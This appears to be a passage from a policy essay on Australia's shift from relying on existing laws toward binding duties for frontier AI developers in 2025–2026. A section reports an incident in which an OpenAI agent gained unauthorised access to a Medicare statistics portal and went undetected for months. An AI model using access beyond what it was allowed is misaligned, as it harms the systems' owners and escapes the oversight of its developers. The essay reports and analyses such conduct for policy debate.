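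General-purpose models are the hardest case for those who argue that existing laws are enough. The commission starts with a particular use of AI and asks what risk it adds. But a company can train a model with dangerous abilities before anyone has chosen a use for it. At that point, there may be no harm to punish under existing law and no obvious regulator to look for one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources identified the training of models as a gap in the law.

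Defenders of Farquhar's position can reply that a rule for all general-purpose models would burden many harmless products, which is a good argument for limiting the rule to the most capable models. They can also reply that fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tools people use. That does not help if the damage is too large or too fast for punishment afterwards to be enough, and better enforcement cannot close a gap where no law applies. Farquhar would presumably answer that such extreme cases are very unlikely.

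## How the government dropped the AI act and then returned to binding rules

Ed Husic had not introduced a bill in parliament when he lost his place in the ministry in May 2025, in a contest between Labor's factions after the federal election. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio, including the unfinished guardrails.

His officials were sceptical of the Tech Council's case against new law. Industry groups, including the council, wanted the government to identify gaps in existing law before it considered any reform. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting Brief*, written to prepare ministers for a meeting with Farquhar and Damian Kassabgi, called this argument "a tactic to delay consideration of regulatory reform". The department later released the brief under freedom of information law.

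The officials also reversed Farquhar's point about uncertainty, saying that businesses wanted certainty but existing law was a confusing patchwork that stifled innovation. They said it left consumers and courts to deal with negligence and discrimination after the harm was done, and to repeat the work in each sector. They gave no more evidence for this than Farquhar gave for his view.

### From the gap analysis to the National AI Plan

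Within three months, the government had decided to look for gaps in existing law first anyway. The Productivity Commission recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails in its August interim report, and Jim Chalmers promised a gap analysis after that month's roundtable.

In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new AI capabilities and share what it learned, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would be key to finding areas that needed more regulation, The Queenslander reported in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The institute's budget is $29.8 million over four years.

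The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) followed on 2 December. The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) had reported the decision against a standalone AI law two days earlier. In the Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Each agency would stay responsible for harms in its own field.

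That chapter does not mention the 2024 guardrails. The law firm MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that this meant there would be no standalone AI act and the guardrails would not become mandatory. Companies were left with voluntary guidance from the National AI Centre, which had published six recommended practices in October.

The chapter lists reviews of separate fields rather than a single gap analysis of the kind Chalmers had described. Treasury had found that consumer law protected buyers of AI products as well as it protected other buyers, and needed only minor clarifications. Work on privacy and copyright law was still under way. The government said only that it was considering reforms to address algorithmic bias, the problem in the hiring example. It asked regulators to report any further gaps to the AI Safety Institute.

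So the government ruled out an AI act before it had finished checking whether it needed one. The Productivity Commission's procedure offers some support for this, because it also keeps existing law as the default while reviews continue. But keeping existing law as the default does not establish that it is good enough.

The Australian Government also conceded that businesses were often unsure about their liability when they adopted AI, and that this could slow innovation. Officials had described much the same problem to Ayres in June as a reason for reform. In December the government chose to address it by explaining existing laws better. It kept the option of going further, saying it would "not hesitate to intervene" if AI needed more regulation.

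### Why the government changed course

Husic says the government "blinked" before Donald Trump, whose administration had threatened trade penalties against countries that regulate American technology companies. Ayres denies this. Neither man is neutral, since Husic had lost his job and Ayres was defending his own policy.

Parts of the Plan fit Husic's account. In it, the Australian Government said it had agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, covering AI among other things, and wanted to reduce "regulatory friction" between countries. But it had already ruled out the copyright exception Farquhar wanted. That exception would have helped AI developers, many of them American, so a government anxious to please the United States might have granted it too.

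Another possible explanation is lobbying. The released briefing shows that the Tech Council had good access to officials. On 13 May 2025, the same month Ayres became minister, Farquhar and Kassabgi met Meghan Quinn, secretary of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary. They agreed to keep discussing the council's policy platform and "creating the right regulatory environment". The department also recorded four events between January and March that the council had attended or chaired, including a ministerial roundtable with several chief executives.

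The meeting of 13 May was with officials, not the minister. The briefing was for a later meeting with ministers and does not show whether that meeting took place. The date of 5 May in its heading must be a mistake, because the text refers to the 13 May meeting in the past tense and an official cleared the document on 3 June.

It is much harder to establish that the council influenced the government than that it had access. Three weeks after Farquhar met the department's two senior officials, the department was still calling his side's argument a delaying tactic, so the meeting had evidently not persuaded it. The council also had access under Husic, who had not withdrawn the guardrails by the time he left. Ministers may have listened to the council and ignored their officials, but a briefing written before a meeting cannot record what anyone said there, and the department withheld the passage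 headed "Sensitivities". The briefing also covers only the council, so it cannot be used to establish that the council had better access than unions or consumer groups.

The government gave the council the approach it wanted on regulation, relying on existing laws, reviewing them for gaps and dropping the AI act. It did not grant the copyright exception, which was Farquhar's most specific request. The Productivity Commission's August advice to rely on existing law could by itself explain why the government dropped the act. Ministers may have had other reasons for welcoming that advice, but the public record can be explained without them. The commission's final report, which called copyright reform premature, does not explain the copyright decision, because the government had already ruled out an exception.

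### The July 2026 announcements

The policy had not changed by April 2026. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that a Senate inquiry had called in 2024 for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. In its reply, the Australian Government (2026) repeated its position on established laws and added that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". The government did not directly accept or reject an AI act.

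On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national framework called the Australian Standards for AI, which he described as "clear, consistent and mandatory". He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the framework's design and said the government aimed to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027.

The name suggests rules for AI systems, but most of the detail concerned the buildings that house them. The government had published expectations for large data centres in March, and the new law would make them binding. According to Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, the next generation of large data centres would have to:

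- underwrite new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure

Albanese also promised that the law would give writers, musicians, artists and journalists control over the use of their work in AI training, including its price. Farquhar had asked for nearly the opposite. When an interviewer asked Ayres whether the standards would support AI that Australia built and owned, he replied that the government would be "legislating standards for large data centres".

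Albanese accepted part of Farquhar's argument about investment. He said that legislating for every possible risk would create "the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". But he thought a single set of mandatory rules would attract investors, because it would bring faster approvals and replace overlapping demands from different levels of government. This is plausible for data centres, because an owner who needs land, power and water already has to deal with several governments and might accept stricter conditions in return for a quick decision.

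According to the government's April reply, Australia had the second-highest capital investment in data centres in the world in 2024, at US$6.7 billion. Husic's guardrails were under consideration for the last four months of that year. The figure suggests that investors were not avoiding Australia, but it is only weak evidence against Farquhar, because companies plan data centres long in advance and the guardrails would hardly have affected their owners.

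Commentators disagreed about how large a change this was. The law firm White & Case thought it reversed the government's earlier direction and meant that the government now believed AI needed its own regulation (*Australian AI Update*, 2026). Ayres called it "a steady evolution" from the Plan through the AI Safety Institute to the data centre expectations. That description is reasonable for data centres, since the government planned to turn its own published expectations into law. But nothing in the Plan's chapter on safety would have led a company to expect a mandatory national framework within eight months.

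Five days after the speech, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton released a set of AI safety priorities. According to the legal scholar Henry Fraser (2026), they covered a digital duty of care for online services, a second round of privacy reform, AI safety at work, consumer risks and a framework for automated decisions by government. The consumer risks included purchases by AI agents and surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer.

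In April, the government had already mentioned the duty of care, privacy reform and the framework for automated decisions. They fit the approach Farquhar and the Productivity Commission favoured, because they mostly change general laws and do not create a law for AI. The law firm Lander & Rogers concluded that AI regulation was back on the agenda in a more targeted form than the 2024 guardrails, and thought the main issue for businesses would be how the separate reforms fitted together.

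### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, so the incident cannot have prompted the July announcements or parliament's decision in August to set up a joint committee on AI. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported.

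Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to that committee in October. He said the company had added monitoring so staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting scheme for such incidents.

The incident is a better test of Farquhar's legal premise than most examples in the debate. Unauthorised access to a computer is already a crime in Australia, whatever tool a person uses. But the offence depends on what a person intended and knew, so it is poorly suited to software that does something its developer did not intend. It also does nothing to ensure that the developer reports the incident promptly, so it could not have shortened the roughly three months before the government found out.

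Parliament could have fixed the reporting problem with a general duty to report computer intrusions, without mentioning AI. This would have fit the commission's approach, but it would not have given anyone the power to inspect a model before an incident, a power the joint committee later recommended.

In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, the committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. One senator was worried about interference after the government was accused of vetting the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

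### Six duties for frontier AI companies

On 10 November, Albanese announced legislation that would impose six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government defined frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

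On the same day, the government released a rapid review it had commissioned after the portal incident and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, Xinhua reported.

The table compares these duties with the earlier policies.

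| Policy | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Ten duties, including testing, human oversight and a complaints process | Existing regulators or an AI regulator (undecided) | Proposal, dropped by December 2025 |
| National AI Plan, December 2025 | Nobody beyond those whom existing laws bind | Compliance with existing laws, plus voluntary guidance | Existing regulators, with advice from the AI Safety Institute | Government policy |
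| Australian Standards for AI, July 2026 | Mainly large data centres, and developers who train models on Australian work | Duties on location, power and water, and respect for artists' control of their work | Not settled in the announcement | Legislation planned for early 2027 |
| Frontier AI proposal, November 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Six duties, including independent evaluation, security controls and incident reports | A new AI safety regulator | Legislation announced, with no date for its introduction |

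### How close the new rules come to an AI act

The November proposal resembles Option 3 in form, the standalone act that Husic's department seemed to prefer in 2024. It would be an AI-specific law that binds companies directly, with its own regulator and penalties.

The new duties are far narrower in scope than Option 3, which would have reached any employer, bank or government agency that used AI in a high-risk way. They would fall on perhaps a handful of developers. They address the 2024 proposal's concern about dangerous abilities in general-purpose models, but only for the narrowest group of companies that the department had considered, and they leave out the other part of the proposal, which dealt with harmful uses.

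The November proposal would do little for the woman whom a hiring tool rejected. It would not require the employer to test the tool, tell her that AI had scored her or let her contest the result. If the tool ran on a frontier model, an independent evaluation of that model might cover cyber or weapons risks without comparing how it scored men and women. She would still depend on anti-discrimination law, and on any protection she eventually gets from the reforms to privacy law and the rules for AI at work.

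The government has therefore not adopted a standalone AI act of the kind considered in 2024, and for everyday uses it still follows the course Farquhar recommended. But it no longer considers existing laws and regulators enough for the most capable models. Farquhar's case was also weakest for these models, because it relied on a judgement that serious dangers were very unlikely. The portal incident was minor, but a model acted outside its limits without the government detecting it, and some of the more serious scenarios begin that way.

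The Tech Council's 2024 objection that an AI regulator would concentrate expertise in one place applies less well to this one. Every agency may need to understand the AI used in its own field, such as hiring software or medical AI, but few have reason to employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, and it would be wasteful for each agency to hire them.

The first reactions from business do not suggest alarm. OpenAI had already backed mandatory reporting, although it had just apologised for a breach and would have found it hard to object. According to EconoTimes, the government presented the November duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, much as Husic's department had presented the guardrails.

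The joint committee delivered its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee also wanted developers to pay for the Australian work they train on, with penalties for those who did not comply, and wanted employers to consult workers earlier, before introducing AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that it backed data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

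Technology executives told the trade press that the recommendations were a solid start, provided that the government acted on them (Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*). They spoke for individual companies, several of which sell software to businesses and would probably not count as frontier developers.

None of the committee's recommendations is law, and the government has not set a date for the frontier bill. The government's definition of a frontier AI company does not say how advanced a model must be. The largest laboratories can assume the law will cover them, but a developer slightly behind them cannot tell whether it will. Until the government publishes a bill, that developer has the same reason to wait that Farquhar described in 2025.
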